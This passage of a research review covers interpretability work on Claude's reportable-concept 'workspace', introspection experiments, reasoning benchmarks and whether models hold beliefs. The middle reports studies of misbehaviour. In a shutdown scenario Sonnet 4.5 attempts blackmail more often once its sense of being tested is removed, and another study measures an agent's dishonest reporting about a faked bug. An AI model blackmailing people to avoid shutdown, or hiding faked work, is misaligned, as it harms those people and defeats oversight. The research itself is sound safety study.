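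A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the right answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in a way that the directions for single number words don't capture.

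### What the model does without the J-space

If the J-space works like a workspace, routine tasks should not depend on it. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages that never named the language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
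| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (It contained one French sentence.) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, but the model relied on it only to name the language or to answer questions about it. Results were similar for eight passages in various languages. The model must therefore also represent the language elsewhere, in a form it uses for writing.

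Claude's running count of the characters in a line showed the same division. While the model simply continued a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number's name, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

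Under the permissive definition, thoughts can therefore also occur outside the J-space. A count that the model uses to decide where to end a line qualifies because it carries information that the model uses, whether or not the model can report it. The J-space seems to contain a narrower group of states that the model can report and apply to whatever it has to do next.

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking its answers. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero. Performance barely dropped on judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text, but translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified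 Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better when it could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

The division is not perfect, however. *J-Space* notes that stronger removals, or removals in later layers, can also make the text incoherent. The pattern also does not always match what people find effortless. For example, the removals impaired trivia recall, which takes most people little deliberate thought.

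### Thoughts or readiness to speak?

The J-lens has some limitations. It can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it, so "prompt injection", an attempt to slip hidden instructions to a model, appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to a thought about how many legs a spider has, but a reader cannot tell this from the list alone. The average also only approximates what the network does with a particular text, and some readings make no sense to the researchers.

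A deeper worry is that a tool built to find what a model is ready to say may find only that. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond to the work, discuss several relevant experiments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one version it then had to name the country, and in another it had to name any country except that one. Removing "France" from the later layers of the J-space made the model less likely to say it in both versions, as expected if those layers prepare speech. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected naming, but the model said "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. The state in those earlier layers helped the model avoid saying "France",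 so it was more than a readiness to speak.

Other results are more ambiguous. In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its J-space, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model may have lost an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, which had held it back. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the commentaries, suggests that the change may only have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test. What a model writes affects what it does next, though Nanda still expects some real effect.

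If a model reasons with things it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to respond with ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on cases in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and the model had to report on the work. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but did not affect the original model. In a second test, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement. Nanda was impressed by the method but thought that various theories could have inspired it, so its success is little evidence for this one in particular.

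Nanda's explanation of why the lens works is that a network needs to store intermediate results in a form that many circuits can read. Outputting the word for a concept is one of many things a model might later do with it, so directions that promote a word will often lie close to the ones the network uses for the concept. On this view, the J-space is a rough map of the model's working memory. Because it is built from directions that promote words, it would miss any concept that the model uses but has no single word for.

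### Is it a global workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark. They had earlier proposed that a conscious machine must be able to make selected information available for flexible use and to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows early signs of the second. For instance, when the researchers told Claude not to think about something and the concept appeared anyway, "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because the instruction itself might have triggered the word.

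Dehaene and Naccache's first draft also objected that nobody had shown "ignition" in the model, meaning the tendency of a faint stimulus in the human brain either to spread widely or to die away. In response, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the model's state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space becomes meaningful, the state settled sharply on one country or the other.

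Another objection was that the J-space has about 25 active directions, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory. But many of these directions are near-synonyms or aspects of one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences from the human workspace, including the lack of a body, self-sustaining activity and lasting memories of events.

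Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness of AI systems, separate three claims. The weakest is that a model can report and reason with some of its representations, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it influences. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules, as in the original theory. They see signs of a unified stream but are not yet convinced, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have no evidence of separate modules.

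Their doubt about the stream is hard to dismiss. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so we would expect those directions to be influential even if each worked through its own mechanism. A small group of attention heads copies J-space content between positions more strongly and faithfully than other content, which is some evidence of a shared mechanism. But the scores for these "broadcast heads" are averages, and each head might carry only some of the concepts. Nobody has yet explained what determines whether a concept enters the J-space.

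Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain but accepts that models have some kind of "cognitive space". With two junior researchers, Nanda tried the method on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 short texts instead of a thousand. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports, though weakly, and instructions to think about something had a moderate effect. The results on silent translation also replicated. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

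On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Swapping "France" may therefore work only because its direction resembles the one for "Paris", a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and considers the core claims replicated. But the evidence for the result that matters most for reasoning still comes mainly from Anthropic's models.

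The replication also showed how much the lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases. One that means "what does it mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous text, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the researchers suppressed this and three similar tokens, Qwen more often missed the joke and praised eggs as a breakfast food. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that models may have other abstract states that the lens misses because English has no single word for them.

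### Can a model notice its own states?

A model can have a concept available to report without noticing that the concept is there. Noticing it would be a form of introspection, which is controversial even in people. Some philosophers and psychologists link introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026).

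Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspection:

- The description is accurate.
- It would have been different if the state had been different.
- The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model registered internally that it was in that state, instead of just turning the state into words.

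Claude's account of how it adds fails the first condition. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to fails the second. Lindsey had only indirect evidence for the fourth.

In the main test, concept injection, Lindsey told a model that researchers could insert "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey then added the activation pattern for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before it mentioned the word, and then identify the word correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, nor did any other publicly released Claude model. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%, so the successes are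 very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The same injections did not produce more yeses, so they do not seem to make the model more inclined to say yes in general. When Lindsey invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of trials. This suggests that it was not saying yes just to get a chance to talk about the injected word.

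An injected concept could affect the model's answer even when the model denied detecting it. With "ocean" injected, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Injections that were too strong made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Even when the model named the right concept, it often added details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt unnatural. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers pointed to the injected concept.

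Base models failed the test. They often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected, and none had more hits than false alarms. Yet Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model too, so reportable concepts are apparently not enough for reliable introspection. Post-training seems to matter a great deal, although some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals also gave many false alarms.

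In another experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, without asking it to look for anything unusual. He then inserted an unrelated answer, such as "bread", as the model's own response. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the answer an accident. But if Lindsey had injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the answer as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer. The model therefore seems to consult its earlier states when it judges whether it meant to say something. People also invent reasons in such cases. In choice blindness experiments, which Dehaene and Naccache mention, people often fail to notice that they received something other than what they chose.

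Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5's reports of injected concepts depend on a small, identifiable part of the network. They injected single J-lens directions, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the question, and it named the concept in most trials. This test is easier than Lindsey's because the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model only had to name the thought, and with nothing injected its most likely answer was "elephant". The researchers also switched off the broadcast heads, the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copy J-space content, and the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

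The researchers also asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions from some of the middle layers, the models wrote just as fluently but in a detached, mechanical tone. The tone changed in the same way when the models described another person's feelings, such as those of someone opening a letter from a friend after years of silence. The J-space therefore affects how models write about experience in general, so the change in tone is poor evidence that models describe themselves accurately.

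## Whether reasoning follows structure or familiar content

The standard way to test reasoning in language models is to keep the structure of a problem, change surface details such as the names, numbers or setting, and check whether accuracy holds. For example, a model that follows the structure and can work out the price of seven apples at 30 cents each should also be able to work out the price of seven pears at 30 cents each. A drop in accuracy, such as GPT-4's failure on rarely used shift ciphers, shows that the model was relying partly on the surface. Stable accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may be following the structure or the new versions may still be close to cases it knows.

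### School problems with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on school mathematics. The researchers turned 100 word problems from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models scored higher on the original problems than on the average new set, perhaps because their training text included some of the originals. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. GPT-4o's score hardly dropped.

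Scores also varied between the new sets, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 would typically be about 4 points above or below 80, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would differ by about 18 points.

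The researchers also made problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the answer is $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it down to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and fell faster as the problems grew. This test provides weaker evidence than changing names does, because added clauses also change the problem's structure and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

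Adding an irrelevant remark to math word problems lowered the accuracy of every model tested, in one case by more than 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Llama 3 8B did no better when first given eight worked examples with similar distractions.

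Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many problems in which a remark like this called for subtraction. If so, the models were matching a pattern in the type of sentence, regardless of whether it affects the number of kiwis. But school problems rarely include irrelevant details, so a pupil might also assume that the remark about small kiwis matters.

### Puzzles that grow longer

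*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) varied the size of four puzzles while keeping their rules the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with similar models that answer directly. On the smallest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a method for solving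 the puzzle did not help.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that one author says was mostly written by the model Claude Opus, argues that the tests confused reasoning with "typing", because some of the failures reflected limits on how much a model can write. Some of the puzzles also had no solution. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The reply also points out that a long solution does not make a problem hard. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each of them.

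The objection about length also weakens the finding that an explicit method did not help, because a model given the method must still carry out every move. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disk puzzle in only 36% of attempts. The collapse is good evidence that these models could not carry out long procedures reliably, but much weaker evidence that they did not understand the puzzle.

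The models in both studies are now old. Reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Any claim that language models cannot do long or unfamiliar mathematics is out of date, but these successes don't establish whether the models follow structure. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) finds that learning abstract structure goes together with success on complex reasoning tasks, but that models are still limited in how well they can combine learned structures in new ways.

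### The same questions for people and models

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of names. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a similar assumption about everyday reasoning by comparing the answers of 142 people, collected online in January 2025, with those of 46 models on the same questions. The 433 questions concerned simple causes and effects, such as whether a glass breaks or which way someone faces after turning around. Each had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

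People got 71% right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%, while the most accurate of the models whose activations the researchers could examine did about as well as people. Small changes affected people's accuracy a great deal. When a nearby object such as a painting lay north of Ali and he turned around, people gave the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 64% when the landmark was a distant one such as a city. Other changes had much larger effects:

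| Question | Correct answer | People who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the (table/stove). Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets (colder/warmer). | colder | 31% |
| The coffee is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The coffee gets (colder/warmer). | colder | 79% |
| The stew is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The stew gets (colder/warmer). | colder | under 1% |

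Models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people also found hard. Gemma 4 12B matched people best. Its accuracy across question types had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, although it got only 61% of the answers right. Simple measures of how common the wording was did not explain the match, which was not complete. For example, Gemma 3 27B got both soup questions wrong.

When the researchers gave a second group another try at the questions they had missed, people tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. But a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an odd story, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. If almost everyone says the stew gets warmer, they probably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat it, since there would otherwise be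 little reason to mention the stove. Even so, people don't have to make that assumption about stew but not coffee, so the content of the story still determines how they interpret it.

### What failure on a variant shows

A model's failure on variants of a problem shows that it does not reason only if a system that reasons would not fail on them. People also fail on such variants, so by this standard people do not reason about those problems either. One could reply that people have an abstract ability that they sometimes fail to use. For example, adults who can explain what an even number is sometimes call 798 odd. But a model might have such an ability too, and its failures would not show that it lacks one.

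The wrong answer to the kiwi problem is informative because it reveals which operation the model carried out. It is evidence against one account of how the model solves such problems, in which it works out what each sentence means for the total and ignores sentences that don't affect it.

Similar content effects in people and models do not show that they reason in the same way. Models learn from text that people wrote, and may have picked up the results of human reasoning without the process. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that training a large transformer to imitate human language is enough to produce these effects, without copying any mechanism from the human mind. Studdiford and Lupyan also point out that people can recognise their mistakes on reflection.

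The most accurate models were less like people because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that post-training may have taught these models to form abstractions suited to the task, but they could only collect the models' answers, so they couldn't test this inside the networks.

### Which parts of the network produce the match

Studdiford and Lupyan examined the attention heads of the other models, whose internal activations they could access. They made two altered versions of each question. Replacing "north" with "south" changed the structure and the correct answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" changed only the content. They then copied each head's activation from each altered question into the model's run on the original and measured the effect on its choice. They classed a head as sensitive to abstract structure if the change from north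 to south had the larger effect, and as sensitive to content if the change from painting to mountain did.

The models had both content-sensitive and abstract heads. The activations of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which questions people would get wrong. Switching off these heads also made the model's answers much less like people's, whereas switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. These results held on average across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because the models match patterns, and suspect that much everyday human reasoning works the same way.

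Part of this result follows from how the two groups of heads were defined. People do better on coffee than on stew, and abstract heads cannot explain that difference because they respond the same way to both. The effect on accuracy does not follow from the definitions. Switching off content-sensitive heads left the models less accurate than switching off abstract heads did, so the models needed content-sensitive heads to get answers right as well as to make the same mistakes as people.

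The study has two other limits. Some abstract processing may take place in the feed-forward networks between the attention steps, and several heads might represent a relation together even if none does so alone. The experiment therefore shows that content affects the answers through identifiable parts of the network, but not that the models lack abstract rules. Studdiford and Lupyan say the same about world models.

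### Structure that carries its content with it

A network can also respond to content and still keep track of structure. The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a mind needs structured representations to be able to think both that cats chase dogs and that dogs chase cats. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that most modern tests check only whether a model's behaviour is systematic, although Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations.

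Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied representations directly. They use a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, which combines each "filler", such as a word, with its "role", such as subject or object. Suppose a network encodes "cats" as (2, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 3). If it simply added the two, it could not tell who was chasing whom. If it first multiplies each word by a code for its role, here (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, the sums differ:

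| Sentence (leaving out the verb) | Words added | Words combined with roles, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |

In this example, the first two numbers always encode the subject. In a real network the codes are much longer and mixed together, so nobody can read them off so easily. The general formula is

activation ≈ W × (sum of filler ⊗ role) + b

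The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one code by every number in the other, and W and b define the mixing. Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In three open language models, it accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activation at the full stop.

Zhang and McCoy then used the formula to change a model's activations. After reading that the actor will see the student, a model should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Copying activations from a sentence about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". Instead of copying, they used their formula to calculate the difference between "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject" and applied that difference to the activations. This had almost exactly the same effect as copying at every layer and position.

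McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same kind of structure in seven language models, and studied one of them on arithmetic, logic and computer code as well as language. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, for example, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. They also fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still predicted the representations of sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. A table with a separate entry for every pair of word and role could not make this prediction. McCoy compares the structure to a pointillist painting, whose patterns emerge only when the viewer steps back from the dots (Newsroom America, *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI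 Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans*, 2026).

Studdiford and Lupyan cite Zhang and McCoy for the possibility that content-sensitive mechanisms produce behaviour that looks abstract. Zhang and McCoy do not argue this, but their formula shows how it could happen. The code for "painting as subject" differs from the code for "mountain as subject", so a head that passes the code on will respond differently when the noun changes. Yet one fixed operation recovers the subject from either code. Studdiford and Lupyan's method would class such a head as content-sensitive, although it may be carrying content within an abstract structure.

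The evidence for such structure comes mostly from simple or carefully chosen material. The researchers also decided in advance which roles to look for, and they do not explain how the networks produce the codes. A model could correctly encode that the stew is on the table and still give the wrong answer because stew and stoves often go together. Both sets of findings could therefore be true, since a model could have a systematic code for who did what and still make inferences that depend heavily on what the things are.

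### Testing an unfamiliar kind of intelligence

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In an interview introduced in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. Psychologists already study babies and animals, which cannot explain their own thinking, and Mitchell argues that AI researchers should adapt those methods. The cautionary example is Clever Hans, the horse that read its trainer's cues.

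Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to his questioners' body language. People discovered this by changing the conditions, for example by having someone ask a question without knowing the answer. A higher score on the original questions would not have revealed it. Researchers studying a model that scores 90% on everyday reasoning likewise need to identify the cues it could have used and remove them one at a time.

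Mitchell's caution applies to failures as well as successes. If a model works differently from a person, a mistake that would be revealing in a person may mean something else in a model. Studdiford and Lupyan's results partly support this caution, because the best models, which matter most for what AI can do today, were less human-like, although the errors of many other models looked surprisingly human.

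### Whether the written steps do the reasoning

The written steps in a chain of thought can serve as working memory that the model uses to reach its answer, and as an explanation of how it got there. They may do one of these well and the other badly, so a chain of thought may not give as direct a view of how the model reaches its answer as it seems to.

The steps probably work as memory. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can read that result and continue from there. Writing out the steps also helped Claude make up for the loss of its J-space.

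How much reasoning models outperform direct models depends on the problem. Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, which the direct models could use for several attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the direct models found a correct answer about as often as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on newer competition problems from 2024, and their lead was larger on problems from 2025. The newer problems may need longer reasoning, or fewer of them may have appeared in the training text. People found the 2025 competition easier than the 2024 one, which suggests that the training text explains the wider gap.

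The steps are less reliable as explanations. When Claude added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Shojaee and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which a model's chain of thought disagreed with its final answer. In their own puzzles, much of the reasoning text contributed nothing to the answer. Models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles that they failed, they often settled on an early mistake and used the remaining tokens on it.

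The kiwi problem shows why it is hard to tell from a model's text alone whether a written step affects the answer. In its text, o1-mini subtracted 5 from 88 and used the result, 83, to get 185. The written step may have caused the error, or the model may already have been disposed to subtract and the text may only have recorded it. A researcher could test this by changing 83 back to 88 in the text and letting the model continue. If the answer changed to 190, the model was using the step, but if it stayed at 185, the step had no effect on the answer.

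Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on questions that people more often got wrong, even within the same type of question. This suggests that the length of a chain of thought reflects how difficult the question is for the model, though it does not show that each sentence describes a step the model took.

### What new mathematics rules out

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science. The conjecture is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. It states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many other results had assumed the hypothesis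 or a stronger version of it. OpenAI's proof passed a computer check, and researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also produced a refutation, and reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which is, roughly, whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that the answer is no. Claude constructed a counterexample in a five-page paper, and a formal version of it passed computer checks.

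These results rule out retrieval as an explanation of the answers as a whole, because a model cannot look up a proof that nobody has written. For 3-SAT, copying the prevailing view would also have misled the model, since so much of the literature assumed the hypothesis. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones, so a proof that only sounds like mathematics would fail. The results therefore also count against the view that models work only from statistics about which words tend to occur together.

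A checker accepts any correct proof, however it was found, so passing the check doesn't show how the models reasoned. They may have followed abstract rules throughout, or they may have recognised that part of a new problem resembled familiar ones, tried many techniques and discarded those that failed. Mathematicians also work in the second way. It would be pattern matching in the broad sense, in which thoughts about algorithms and operators lead to new thoughts.

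Some of the structure might also lie outside the network's activations. A long argument requires keeping track of what has been proved and what remains, and a model can do some of this in text that it writes and reads back. To find out how much of the work happens in the text and how much in the activations, researchers would have to change both and see whether the proof still succeeds. Only the developers could currently run that experiment for the proofs of 2026, because the models that found them are internal.

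## Whether models have beliefs

A mathematician may assume a claim in order to refute it, without believing it. A model that proves theorems might likewise have thoughts without beliefs.

Philosophers look for beliefs in two main ways. Representationalists treat a belief as an internal state, so they would search a model's activations for a state that marks statements as true. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, assuming it acts rationally. On their view, the system's internal workings don't directly matter.

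In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world, and they think the usual sceptical arguments fail. But nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. For example, someone who believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but not if they enjoy getting wet. A person's actions therefore reveal their beliefs only when considered together with their desires, and only if those desires are fairly stable. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's answers are consistent enough to be explained by goals. They consider the evidence inconclusive, although the way models play games suggests that models can carry out complex plans.

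### Contact with a world that can correct a belief

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. An encyclopedia contains the fact that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it. Suppose Alice asks Bob and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob can look at a map, ask someone else or go there, and he can change his mind if he was wrong. The chatbot can do none of this. The network inside it has learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", just as "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle".

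Shanahan also makes the stronger claim that the mechanisms inside a network cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this again infers how a system works inside from the task it performs. A model might keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

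This reply does not affect the condition about evidence, which concerns the whole system and not only the network. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the original paper was about when to use the word "belief" and was not meant to prove that models lack something. The word applies most naturally when someone walks over to a pot, sees whether it is full of water, and adjusts what they say. Applying it to models requires fewer qualifications as developers add images, web search, the ability to run code and, eventually, a body.

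By this standard, the argument is much stronger against the simple chatbots of 2022 than against later systems. An agent that says a program works, runs it, reads the error message and corrects itself has done something quite like looking into the pot. It may have access only to a computer, but it can still find out there that it was wrong.

### Searching for truth with probes

If a network represents whether a statement is true, a probe might be able to detect this. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave a language model about 6,000 simple statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using only the activations near the end of each statement. The probes did well on subjects they had not been trained on. Each was trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, so it could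 not succeed just by learning about animals or cities.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with another model, LLaMA 30B, and their probes classified 81 to 83% of statements about science correctly. They then negated some of these statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe whose answers never changed when a statement was negated would have scored about 18%, so negation seems to have changed these probes' answers only some of the time. They also trained new probes on all the original statements plus 550 negated statements about companies, but these still classified only 53 to 60% of the negated science statements correctly.

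More varied training data would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper problem. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can confidently label as true or false. Most of the true ones are also widely believed and easy to find in textbooks, so a probe may learn to detect one of these properties instead of truth.

Even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes, because the model may not use the information the way the probe does. A man whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong can make excellent forecasts by reversing them, but those forecasts are not what his uncle believes.

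Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". For each pair, a probe produces two numbers between 0 and 1, p₁ and p₂, and training reduces a penalty:

penalty = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from answering 0.5 every time by giving that answer a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.0001 for answers of 0.99 and 0.01. The penalty doesn't depend on which statement is true, yet Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model might represent a statement as true while writing that it was false.

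When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, the probes had a very low penalty but were only 50 to 57% accurate. In the last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average score of 0.97 and their negations an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which, like truth, distinguishes the two statements in every pair.

Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer texts, such as film reviews, and had adjusted the activations to hide such differences in wording. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the same adjustment without success, though they expect a better one could work. But consistency alone cannot show that a probe has found truth, because other properties also satisfy the formula. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is not both.

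### Four standards for an internal belief

The same two philosophers then asked what a better method should look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What it requires of the internal state |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | On questions the model should be able to answer, the state mostly marks true statements as true |
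| Coherence | It treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives paraphrases the same verdict, and also works for combinations such as "A and B" |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers |
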